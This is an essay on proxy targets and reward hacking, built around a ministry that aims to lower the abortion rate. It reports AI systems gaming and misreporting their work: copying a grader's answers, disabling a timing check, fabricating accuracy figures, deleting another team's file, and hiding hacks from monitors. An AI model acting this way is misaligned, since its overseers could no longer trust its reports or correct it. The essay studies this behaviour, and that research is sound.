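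The other debatable case is a program that gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues treated lower total costs for the patient as the true goal. At the prices they used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks used so much insulin that the patient still paid more overall. A patient who could afford the larger networks' treatment might still prefer it, so here too, whether they did worse depends on the goal.

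In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, as the program switched to a different kind of behavior. Someone who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad programs by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted program. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random bad program as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50 percent. On the merging task with speed as the proxy, three detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 percent.

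That task was also the only one they tested in which the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated, so a designer who checked the correlation might have noticed the problem. In most of the other tasks, the two had a strong positive correlation, and reward hacking still occurred.

These programs were tiny by today's standards. They had learned only to raise a number in one simulation and could not have had any concept of a commute. They are good evidence of how a system pursues a measure when it has no understanding of the goal behind it, but a language model that can explain the goal in detail might behave differently.

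### Reward hacking in language models

Language models understand a good deal about what people want, but some still hack the measures used to score them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes tests of o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. In one test, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure the running time.

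How often o3 hacked its reward varied greatly between sets of tasks. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it counted 39 hacks in 128 runs, including hacks in all 21 runs of one task. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made cheating easier and may have prompted the model to try it. People who attempted METR's tasks also had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

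*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four companies on tasks that they could complete honestly. In one run, o3 was asked to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, but it came across a file with the grader's precomputed answers and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was asked to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy, but it made up plausible accuracy figures and attached an empty file in place of the trained model.

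Each task also had a hard version, with more data, tighter limits and the same loopholes. All 13 models hacked more often on the hard versions. The table shows the percentage of runs with a hack for five of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

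Thaman proposes that a model takes the shortcut when honest work takes many more steps than cheating. An honest solution typically took 12 steps on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones. If this is right, a model's good behavior on easy tests is weak evidence of how it will behave on very difficult tasks, such as lowering a country's abortion rate by acceptable means.

The two DeepSeek models share the same design and initial training, but DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning. The gap between them suggests that training on scores encourages hacking, though their later training also differed in other ways. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found the same pattern in four pairs of models. In each pair, the version with more reinforcement learning hacked 32 to 170 percent more often.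 The average increase was 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on other tasks. Much of the training had used mathematics and coding problems, so the hacking seems to have spread, to a lesser degree, to tasks unlike those used in training.

Five of the eight settings don't involve coding, and two of these resemble the government cases. In one, a model records sales on the last day of the quarter, and the valid sales won't meet its quota. It can reach the quota by logging a colleague's sale or one with a forbidden discount, much as an official might fill a sterilization quota with doubtful consent forms. In the other, a model must send every customer a link for rating its service. Some models left out the link more often when the customer was angry. The ratings they received were genuine, but the average covered only the customers they had chosen to ask.

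Text games gave similar results. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in games such as Wordle, including a hidden file with the solution, and recorded whether a model used them. Twelve models played series of three games, and the rate of using at least one loophole ranged from 8.5 percent (GPT-5.4) to 28.5 percent (Grok 4.1 Fast). In longer series of Wordle games, a model that had used a loophole once almost always did so again. These figures may overstate bad intent, because just opening the solution file counted as using a loophole, and the basic instructions gave only the rules of the game.

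Newer models vary even more widely. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model it had tested with the same software. (OpenAI had to approve the post before METR published it.) METR was estimating the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

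Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's reward-hacking test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

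The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a rival test called CheatBench after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11 percent, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, at 39 percent. Any OpenAI model on the list must therefore have cheated at least 39 percent of the time, although an OpenAI model leads Gray Swan's ranking. The two tests use different tasks and may cover different model versions.

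For these reasons, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test language models, warns against combining rates from different tests into one. A rate means little unless the testers report what counted as a hack, whether the model could see the scoring code, and how many runs they did. However, the tests consistently show that some widely used models hack often and others rarely, so giving a capable system a score does not make hacking unavoidable.

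Closing loopholes also helps. When Thaman protected the grading files, checked each step and rejected malformed answers, the share of runs with a hack fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, with almost no loss of honest success. However, these patches work against tricks the tester already knows about, and Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler ones.

Most of the hacks in these tests resemble a false zero, because the model forges or copies a result and an honest audit would expose it. One of Gray Swan's scenarios comes closer to the true zero in the abortion example. An agent that had to free up space on a shared storage system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The deletion did free the space, so checking the amount of free space would not have revealed the harm.

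### Knowing the intention and acting on it

People who expect a capable system to reject the sterilization plan usually point out that a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people who want fewer abortions talk about contraception, help for mothers or legal limits. It can infer that "fewer abortions" does not mean "no people" at least as well as a new civil servant could. A cautious minister could also have the system describe its plan before letting it act.

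Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, gave the usual reply in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He argued that knowing what people meant does not make a system pursue it. He added that developers have to give a system its goals early, when it is less capable. If those goals are wrong, the system has no reason to correct them once it is intelligent enough to see the mistake. The developers could make "do what we mean" the goal, but they would have to build that in correctly too.

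The point about timing applies less to systems whose developers train goals and understanding together, as with language models. Such a system may already know what people mean by "fewer abortions" when its developers start training it to follow instructions, and they can use that knowledge in the training.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, argued in a 2023 essay, *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could already judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He concluded that developers had something close to a usable description of human values, which he thought earlier writers had expected to be very hard to get. He did not claim that a model would act on those judgments. Yudkowsky replied that putting human values into an AI's predictions is different from putting them into its preferences,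 and that he had always worried about the preferences.

Barnett's point matters for the ministry even if Yudkowsky is right. The ministry could ask a language model to grade each plan by whether a sensible minister would approve of it, and then have the planner aim for a high grade instead of a low abortion rate. The plan that ends conception would get a failing grade. The grade would be a far better proxy than the rate, but it would still be a proxy, and a planner that searched hard enough might find bad plans that the model graded highly.

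METR's results with o3 show that a system can describe what the user wants and do something else, as Bensinger said it could. After o3 had planned to steal the scorer's answer, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On one task, METR tried adding an instruction to solve the problem as intended, or one not to cheat, and o3 still planned to hack in most of its 20 attempts with each wording. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 attempts.

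This does not show that o3 would end conception if someone asked for fewer abortions. The tasks were coding problems with automatic scores, much like those in its training, and METR notes that a model may treat such a task as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome. On some tasks, o3's output consistently described its hacks as what the user wanted, so some of the hacking may have come from misunderstanding. In later tests by Roth and colleagues, which used games, explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the hacking rate for every model tested, though not to zero.

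The low rates of the best models in 2026 suggest that developers can train most of this behavior away, but METR warned against relying on that. If developers punish a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking, they also reward any hack the monitor misses. A model that has learned to cheat less visibly can therefore have the same measured rate as one that has stopped cheating.

None of these benchmarks gives a model a social policy goal such as a lower abortion rate, so they provide only indirect evidence about the example. A direct test could put a model in charge of a simulated health ministry whose available programs include one that ends conception. In one group of runs, the model would get the goal in words, and in another it would get only the rate as a score. In a third, it would get the goal in words after long training on the rate. Models that get only the words would very probably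 choose ordinary programs. It is much harder to guess what models trained on the rate would do when given the same words.

### Treating the target as evidence

If a system can know the goal and still pursue the measure, a natural remedy is to make it pursue its best estimate of the goal and treat the written target as a clue to it. People interpret speech this way all the time. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red will usually infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

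Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same reasoning to reward functions. They assume that a designer writes a proxy that would lead to good results in the situations she has in mind. A planner that knows those situations can reason backwards from the proxy to the goals that would have led her to write it. The assumption is:

> probability that the designer writes a proxy ∝ exp(*β* × *V*)

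Here *V* is how well the planner would serve the designer's true goal, on average, if it followed that proxy in the situations she considered. *β* measures her skill at choosing proxies, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The method has five steps.

1. List the possible true goals and how likely each one is before reading the target.
2. Work out how the planner would behave under each proxy the designer could have written, in the situations she considered.
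3. For each possible goal, use the formula to calculate how likely a designer with that goal would be to write the target she did write.
4. Combine these with the starting probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.
5. Choose a plan that does well even under the worst of the goals that remain plausible.

Suppose a minister thinks only of contraception, sex education and money for poor mothers, and writes the target "lowest abortion rate". The planner compares two goals she may have. Under goal A, each point off the rate is worth 1 and nothing else matters. Under goal B, women's freedom to have children is also worth 50. Every plan she thought of leaves that freedom intact, so goal B adds 50 to each of them and does not change which is best. She would therefore have written the same target under either goal. The planner can infer from it that she wants a lower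 rate, but not how much she values that freedom.

It then compares a contraception program, which lowers the rate by 10, with the plan that ends conception, which lowers the rate by 21. Values are relative to the plans the minister considered, so leaving women's freedom intact counts as zero and ending it counts as −50 under goal B.

| Plan | Value under goal A | Value under goal B | Worst case |
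|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception program | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ending conception | 21 | −29 | −29 |

The planner chooses contraception, although nobody specified that sterilizing the population was wrong. This improves on a list of patches because the designer does not have to foresee the plan the method rules out.

The last step is essential, because a planner that maximized the average and gave goal A a 90 percent chance would value ending conception at 16 (0.9 × 21 − 0.1 × 29) and choose it over contraception at 10. The zero point also matters. If the planner gave contraception 50 points for preserving freedom and gave ending conception none, the worst cases would be 10 for contraception and 21 for ending conception, so it would end conception. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points and got the best results with the average conditions of the situations the designer had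 considered, which the table uses.

The experiments in "Inverse Reward Design" used a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer prefers dirt paths to grass and writes the reward without considering lava, which appears only later. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. In another version, two sensors always agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which one of them mistook for the target. The robot that used inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors recognized.

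A ministry could copy this by requiring a plan to do well on two measures that normally move together, but this protects against an unwanted plan only if that plan does well on one measure and badly on the other. If nobody conceived, the abortion rate and the rate of unintended pregnancy would both be zero, so requiring both to be low would not rule out a plan that prevented all conception.

The robot did worse when software first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the software sometimes labelled lava as a target. The planner could make the same kind of mistake if its software sorted every program into "contraception", "education" or "benefits". It might file universal sterilization under contraception, as an unusually effective kind. Nothing about the plan would then look new, so the planner would have no reason to be cautious.

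The method has other limits, several of which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that avoids whatever is unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and such a planner might reject a new and better contraceptive. The method can't easily distinguish a new feature that matters from one that doesn't, unless its starting probabilities already reflect what people care about. The true goal must also be among those it considers. Their robot dealt with only a few kinds of terrain, whereas a national policy affects thousands of things.

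The planner must also know which plans the designer had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, defines the problem so that the planner knows which proxies the designer could have chosen and how each would have worked in the situations she considered. Suppose the planner wrongly believed that the minister had considered universal sterilization. It would conclude that she knew the target allowed this plan and wrote the target anyway, and so it would mistake her oversight for strong evidence of goal A.

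### Asking when unsure

A planner that doesn't know whether the minister has goal A or goal B can ask her. *Inverse Reward Design* suggests such questions as the next step. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a system that first infers the likely goals and then asks about the situations where it is least certain. In the example, the obvious question is whether women must remain able to have children.

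Suppose the planner that maximizes the average gives goal A a 90 percent chance. If it doesn't ask the minister, it ends conception and expects 16 points. If it asks, it ends conception only if the minister has goal A and otherwise chooses contraception, so it expects 0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 10 = 19.9 points. The answer is therefore worth 3.9 points. At 99 percent, it is worth only about 0.4. If the delay from asking loses one point, the planner stops asking once it gives goal A more than about a 97 percent chance, which is dangerous if the minister has a different goal.

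*Expectation Alignment* (2024) instead bases the system's questions on what the designer wrongly believes about the system. A minister may write "lowest abortion rate" because she assumes that the planner can only fund clinics, and the target would be adequate for such a planner. A system that identified her mistake could ask about the powers she didn't realize it had.

Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues had already built uncertainty about the goal into a more general model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Researchers now often call models of this kind *assistance games*. A person and a machine act in the same world and get the same payoff, which depends on the person's goal, but only the person knows what that goal is. The machine does best by learning the goal from what the person does and says, and the person does best by acting in ways that teach the machine.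 A written target is then one piece of evidence about the goal among many, and the minister's horrified look at a draft plan would be another.

The same researchers' *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows why such a machine might let people stop it. If the minister would block the plan only when it worked against her goal, a planner that is unsure of that goal expects to do at least as well by letting her decide as by acting without her. This advantage disappears if the planner is certain of the goal, and it can reverse if the minister often blocks good plans by mistake. A planner with the wrong list of possible goals could learn from her for years and become confident in a goal she doesn't have.

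People's answers are also easy to influence. A minister might say yes to "a free, permanent, fully effective contraceptive for every citizen" and no to "compulsory sterilization", though both could describe the same plan. Training a system to win approval encourages it to use the first wording. METR raises this concern about reinforcement learning in general, because training may reward a model for convincing the judge instead of following the user's wishes.

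Asking the minister's supporters a plain question would probably be enough to rule out the plan that ends conception, because nearly all of them would say no, whatever their reason for wanting a low abortion rate. But some of them also oppose ordinary contraception. A planner that guarded against the worst case across all their goals would find an objection to almost every program and might do nothing. It could ask the coalition which goal to follow, but if the members haven't yet agreed on one, they can't give it an answer.

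## Choosing a proxy for a policy goal

A coalition whose members want fewer abortions for different reasons still needs a numerical measure of whether its policy is working. A good proxy is one that officials can improve only, or mainly, by doing things that also serve the goal.

### Alignment between the measure and the goal

Economists study this problem as one of pay. An employer can't observe everything an employee contributes, so it pays a bonus on something it can measure. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons 2001) sets out a simple model of this that George Baker used to explain what makes a good measure. Here is how the model works for a ministry and an official who can take two actions.

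1. One unit of effort on action 1 improves the goal by *f*₁ and the measure by *g*₁. For action 2 the effects are *f*₂ and *g*₂.
2. The ministry pays a bonus of *b* for each point by which the measure improves.
3. Effort of *a* on an action costs the official *a*²/2. She therefore puts *b* × *g*₁ into action 1 and *b* × *g*₂ into action 2, since any further effort would cost her more than it earned.
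4. The ministry chooses the *b* that makes the improvement in the goal, minus the cost of the effort, as large as possible.

The best bonus is:

> *b* = (length of *f* ÷ length of *g*) × cos *θ*
>
> cos *θ* = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) ÷ (length of *f* × length of *g*)

Here *f* and *g* are arrows with coordinates (*f*₁, *f*₂) and (*g*₁, *g*₂), *θ* is the angle between them, and an arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The ratio of lengths only adjusts for scale. The cosine shows how well the measure is aligned with the goal. It is 1 if both respond to the actions in the same proportions, 0 if working on the measure has no net effect on the goal, and negative if working on the measure harms the goal.

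Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, interprets the square of the cosine as the share of the greatest possible benefit that the ministry can get by paying the official according to the measure, provided that it sets the best bonus and she doesn't mind risk. If she does mind, noise also makes a measure less valuable, because she wants compensation for the chance of bad luck. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, therefore describes a measure by both its distortion and its risk.

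A high correlation with the goal doesn't guarantee a high cosine. Gibbons gives the example of a company's stock price and the accounting earnings of one of its divisions, which may be highly correlated because the business cycle affects both. But a manager who is paid based on those earnings will neglect work that benefits the company only in the long run. The abortion rate and the rate of unintended pregnancy may likewise rise and fall together because of a recession or a change in the age at marriage. That correlation is of little use for predicting what happens when a ministry starts paying for reductions in one of them.

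### Two actions, then a third

Suppose the ministry can expand access to contraception or close abortion clinics. The invented numbers below show how much one unit of effort improves each measure or goal, so a positive number for the abortion rate means the rate falls.

| | Contraceptive access | Closing clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Measure: lower abortion rate | 3 | 3 |
| Measure: less unintended pregnancy | 3 | 0 |
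| Goal: women carry out their own intentions | 3 | −2 |
| Goal: fewer fetal deaths | 3 | 3 |

Closing clinics scores −2 for women's intentions because it stops some women from ending pregnancies they don't want to continue. For this goal and the abortion rate, the numerator of the cosine is 3 × 3 − 2 × 3 = 3. Their lengths are about 3.61 and 4.24, so the cosine is 3 ÷ 15.3, or 0.20. The cosine for this goal and unintended pregnancy is 9 ÷ 10.8, or 0.83. A ministry with this goal could therefore get 69 percent of the possible benefit by paying for less unintended pregnancy, but only 4 percent by paying for a lower abortion rate.

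If the goal is instead fewer fetal deaths, the abortion rate is the better proxy, because it has a cosine of 1 with the goal, compared with 0.71 for unintended pregnancy.

The ministry gets even the 4 percent only if it keeps the bonus small. When the goal is women's intentions, the best bonus on the abortion rate is one-sixth. If the ministry pays a bonus of 1 instead, the official puts 3 units of effort into each action, which improves the goal by 3 but costs 9. Strong incentives may therefore make a badly aligned measure wasteful even if it is useful with weak ones.

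A third action, forced sterilization, improves both measures by 10 per unit of effort but sets back women's intentions by 10. Its effect on the goal of fewer fetal deaths depends on what people mean by that goal. Taken literally, the goal improves by 10, because there are fewer fetuses to die. But nearly everyone who holds this goal would condemn the sterilizations, so −10 describes their view better.

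| Goal | Actions | Cosine with abortion rate | Cosine with unintended pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's intentions | Two | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Women's intentions | Three | −0.84 | −0.82 |
| Fewer fetal deaths | Two | 1 | 0.71 |
| Fewer fetal deaths, taken literally | Three | 1 | 0.96 |
| Fewer fetal deaths, as people mean it | Three | −0.69 | −0.80 |

Adding one new action makes the good proxy for women's intentions almost as bad as the poor one. The perfect score for the literal goal shows a limit of the formula, which can compare a measure only with the goal that someone has written down.

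Using a cosine also means assuming that all actions are equally easy. Budde shows that a measure should be judged by how well the official's resulting effort matches the effort the employer would want, which depends on how hard each action is for her. If a unit of forced sterilization is 1,000 times as hard for her as a unit of the other actions, the adjusted figure for unintended pregnancy and women's intentions is 0.82, nearly what it was with two actions. Courts, newspapers, and doctors who refuse to take part all make forced sterilization harder. So unintended pregnancy may be a good measure in a country with strong courts but a dangerous one under a government like India's during the Emergency.

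### Work that the measure leaves out

In this model, effort on one action doesn't make the other harder. Most employees have limited time, however, and a bonus for one task draws attention away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed salary can be best, as opponents argued, even when test scores are accurate and teachers respond strongly to bonuses.

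A family planning nurse is in a similar position. Her employer can easily count the contraceptive implants she fits, but not how well she explains the side effects and listens to the patient. The harder this counseling is to measure, the weaker the bonus for implants should be. This result assumes she will do some of both for a fixed salary, which is plausible for most nurses.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider remedies other than pay. An employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and pay a bonus only in the first. A clinic could pay its supply manager for never running out of pills and pay its counselors a fixed salary. Separating the tasks is harder when one nurse has to do both at the same appointment. The employer can also forbid some activities, and Holmstrom and Milgrom expect more of these rules where performance is hard to measure. In the example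 with three actions, an enforceable ban on forced sterilization does far more good than any adjustment of the bonus.

Another remedy is to choose people who care about the neglected task. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, argues that companies do best to hire managers whose preferences lean toward what the company measures badly, because the company can then tie pay strongly to what it measures well. A ministry with a target for unintended pregnancy might appoint a program director known for insisting on consent. This works only while she stays in the job, and it would be unwise to rely on it alone.

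None of this means that bonuses usually fail. Gibbons mentions a car windshield installation company whose output rose after it began paying workers by the piece. But fitting windshields is a narrow, easily checked task, and few social policies resemble it.

### Testing a proxy against the real outcome

Medical researchers use a proxy, called a *surrogate endpoint*, when a trial would otherwise have to wait years for patients to fall ill or die. Blood pressure is a familiar one that works. Patients can't feel the benefit of lowering it, but Ellenberg (1993) notes in *Surrogate endpoints* that trials had amply shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so makers of new blood-pressure drugs needed only to show that their drugs lowered blood pressure.

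Suppressing irregular heartbeats also looked like a good proxy for preventing deaths after a heart attack. Patients who have many irregular beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. Patients received encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo, as *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate. The trial's 1991 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* listed 63 deaths among 755 patients on these two drugs and 26 among 743 on the matching placebo.

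Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. Closing abortion clinics could produce the same result if the goal is for pregnancy to follow women's intentions. Closures lower the abortion rate, and women may well have more control over pregnancy where that rate is low, but closures take some of that control away.

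In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of such methods, lists his conditions, which in plain words are:

1. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
2. Once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a person received adds nothing to the prediction.
3. A treatment that changes the surrogate also changes the average true outcome.

In the example with two actions, the abortion rate fails the second condition if the goal is women's intentions. A fall of 3 in the rate may have come from contraception, which improves the goal by 3, or from closing clinics, which worsens it by 2, so a minister has to know which action caused the fall. Unintended pregnancy also fails, because closing clinics harms the goal without changing the measure, but it is still a useful measure, with a cosine of 0.83. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological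 disease* calls Prentice's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and the example supports that view.

### The surrogate index

If no single surrogate captures the whole effect of a treatment, several together might. Susan Athey and colleagues combine them into a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-term outcome from many short-term ones. A ministry could use such an index if it wants to know whether a new contraception program will help women have children when they want them, but can't wait five years for the answer.

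1. It takes older records that follow women for five years. Among those who were still using a method of their choice after six months, 80 percent later had the pregnancies they wanted and no others. Among the rest, 60 percent did.
2. It runs the new program as a randomized experiment for six months. In the program, 70 percent of women are still using a method, compared with 50 percent in the control group.
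3. It predicts the long-term result for each group. That gives 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74 percent with the program and 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 percent without it, so the estimated benefit is 4 percentage points.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind this. The experiment must be properly randomized. *Surrogacy* requires that the program affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term ones. *Comparability* requires that the short-term outcomes predict the long-term one equally well in the old records and in the experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that both of these require a relationship to stay the same, surrogacy between treated and untreated people and comparability between old and new data.

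If a program pressed women to keep using a method, continued use would no longer be a reliable sign of success. Women in the older records continued because the method suited them, but women under pressure might continue while wanting a child, and the index would still count each of them as a probable success.

A proxy can also mislead when something unrecorded affects both the short-term and the long-term outcomes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the index can then overstate a benefit or even get its direction wrong. For example, women with a supportive partner may find it easier both to keep using a method and to have children when they want them. The ministry would then credit the method with some of the partner's effect.

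### What online companies have learned

Large online companies run tens of thousands of experiments a year, so online companies have tested more proxies than anyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. Participants agreed that the long-term effect of a change usually has the same sign as the short-term effect. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time.

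The exceptions tend to involve quality. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off the parts of its ranking system that demote clickbait and similar material. After a month these users were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active than other users, so the first month's results were a poor guide to the long-term effect.

The participants also preferred simple proxies to elaborate indices, because colleagues stop trusting an index when nobody can explain why it moved. The best predictor of a long-term effect was often the same metric measured over a short period. The participants still concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

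Companies with many past experiments can choose a proxy by checking which short-term effects went with good long-term ones. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, do this with 307 experiments on a recommendation system. They define a proxy's quality as:

> quality = *r* ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ spread)

Here *r* is the correlation between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the long-term outcome. *Noise* is the variance of the error in measuring the proxy in one experiment, and *spread* is the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments.

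Suppose a survey of unintended pregnancy has an *r* of 0.9, but in a small experiment its noise is 8 times the spread. Its quality is 0.9 ÷ √(1 + 8), or 0.3. The number of women who start contraception has an *r* of only 0.6, but its noise is 0.44 times the spread, so its quality is 0.6 ÷ √(1 + 0.44), or 0.5, which makes it the better proxy. With 100 times as many women, the noise in both measures shrinks by a factor of 100, and the survey becomes the better proxy, with a quality of about 0.87 compared with 0.60. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment as well as on the goal. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found the same tension in practice, where the proxies that responded fastest tended to be less informative about the long term.

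A health ministry has few past experiments, so it can use the reasoning more easily than the method. Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that the next experiment resembles the earlier ones. Past trials of leaflets, free pills and clinic opening hours can't show how well a proxy would track the policy goal under forced sterilization.

### Health cost as a proxy for health need

A proxy can predict well on average and still fail one group of people. A well-known example is the software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in a 2019 paper in *Science*. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more.

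The software predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients. But at the same level of illness, Black patients' care cost less, partly because they had more trouble getting it. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to receive the same score. Among patients with scores just high enough for automatic enrollment in the program, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that without this gap, Black patients would make up 46.5 percent of those the software selected, up from 17.7 percent.

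The problem came from the choice of what to predict, so checking the accuracy of the predictions would not have exposed it. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a direct measure of illness, separately for each group. When they worked with the software's maker to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84 percent.

Abortion statistics could mislead in the same way. If poor women in a region can't afford the journey to a clinic, the region will have few abortions. A ministry that allocated contraception by the abortion rate would then send little to the women with the most unintended pregnancies.

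### Unintended pregnancy as an official target

Healthy People 2030, a U.S. federal list of health targets for the decade, aims to reduce the share of pregnancies that are unintended, which is close to one of the measures in the worked example. The Department of Health and Human Services page *Reduce the proportion of unintended pregnancies* gives a baseline of 39.7 percent for 2015 and a target of 31.4 percent.

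Surveys ask women who have been pregnant what they wanted just before they conceived. The small number who say they were indifferent count as having intended the pregnancy. An unintended pregnancy counts the same in this measure whether it ends in a birth or an abortion, so closing clinics doesn't directly improve the measure.

The denominator is all pregnancies, so this measure, like the abortion ratio, improves when couples have more wanted babies. At the baseline, 397 of every 1,000 pregnancies were unintended. If women had 264 more intended pregnancies, the unintended share would fall to 31.4 percent even if no unintended pregnancies were prevented.

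HHS set the target of 31.4 percent by extending the past trend, so the country would probably reach it anyway, and reaching it would be weak evidence that a program had worked. In 2026, after the source of the data changed its estimates, HHS replaced the earlier baseline of 43.0 percent for 2013 and lowered the target from 36.5 percent. Anyone who compared the new baseline with the old target would conclude that the country had already made half of the planned improvement.

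The rate among only women who wish to avoid pregnancy is a better measure in this respect, because an increase in intended pregnancies doesn't directly lower it. It also shows large differences in how well women can carry out their intentions. According to the Guttmacher Institute, it ranged in 2015–2019 from 35 per 1,000 such women in Western Europe to 258 in Middle Africa.

### "Unmet need" and its critics

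International programs have relied more on *unmet need* for contraception. Under the United Nations' development goals for 2000–2015, a married, sexually active woman of reproductive age had an unmet need if she wanted to avoid pregnancy for the next two years but used no method of family planning. *Is There an 'Unmet Need' for Family Planning?*, published in The New Atlantis, traces the term to a 1978 article and argues that the concept is deeply flawed.

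Critics mainly object that the measure treats wanting to avoid pregnancy as wanting contraception. The economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that it counts women who dislike the side effects, rarely have sex or have religious objections. In surveys from 51 countries, only about 4 to 8 percent of married women with an unmet need gave lack of access, including cost, as a reason for not using a method. Yet a 2014 billboard in Times Square said that over 200 million women wanted contraception but couldn't get it. If those percentages held for all 225 million women in a report from that year, 9 to 18 million would give lack of access as a reason.

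Many answers are also less definite than the measure implies. In a 2003 survey in three African countries, between a quarter and 43 percent of the women who said they didn't want to become pregnant for at least two years also said that becoming pregnant soon would be a small problem or no problem.

The critics are right about the billboard, but they go too far if they conclude that most of these women need nothing. A woman who gave up the pill because it made her ill might want a different method if her clinic had one. The New Atlantis itself reports that women who had stopped using a modern method made up 38 percent of unmet need in 34 surveys. Some of them had made a considered choice, and others had received poor care. The measure counts both groups together, so it is a reasonable prompt for further questions but a bad estimate of how many contraceptives to buy.

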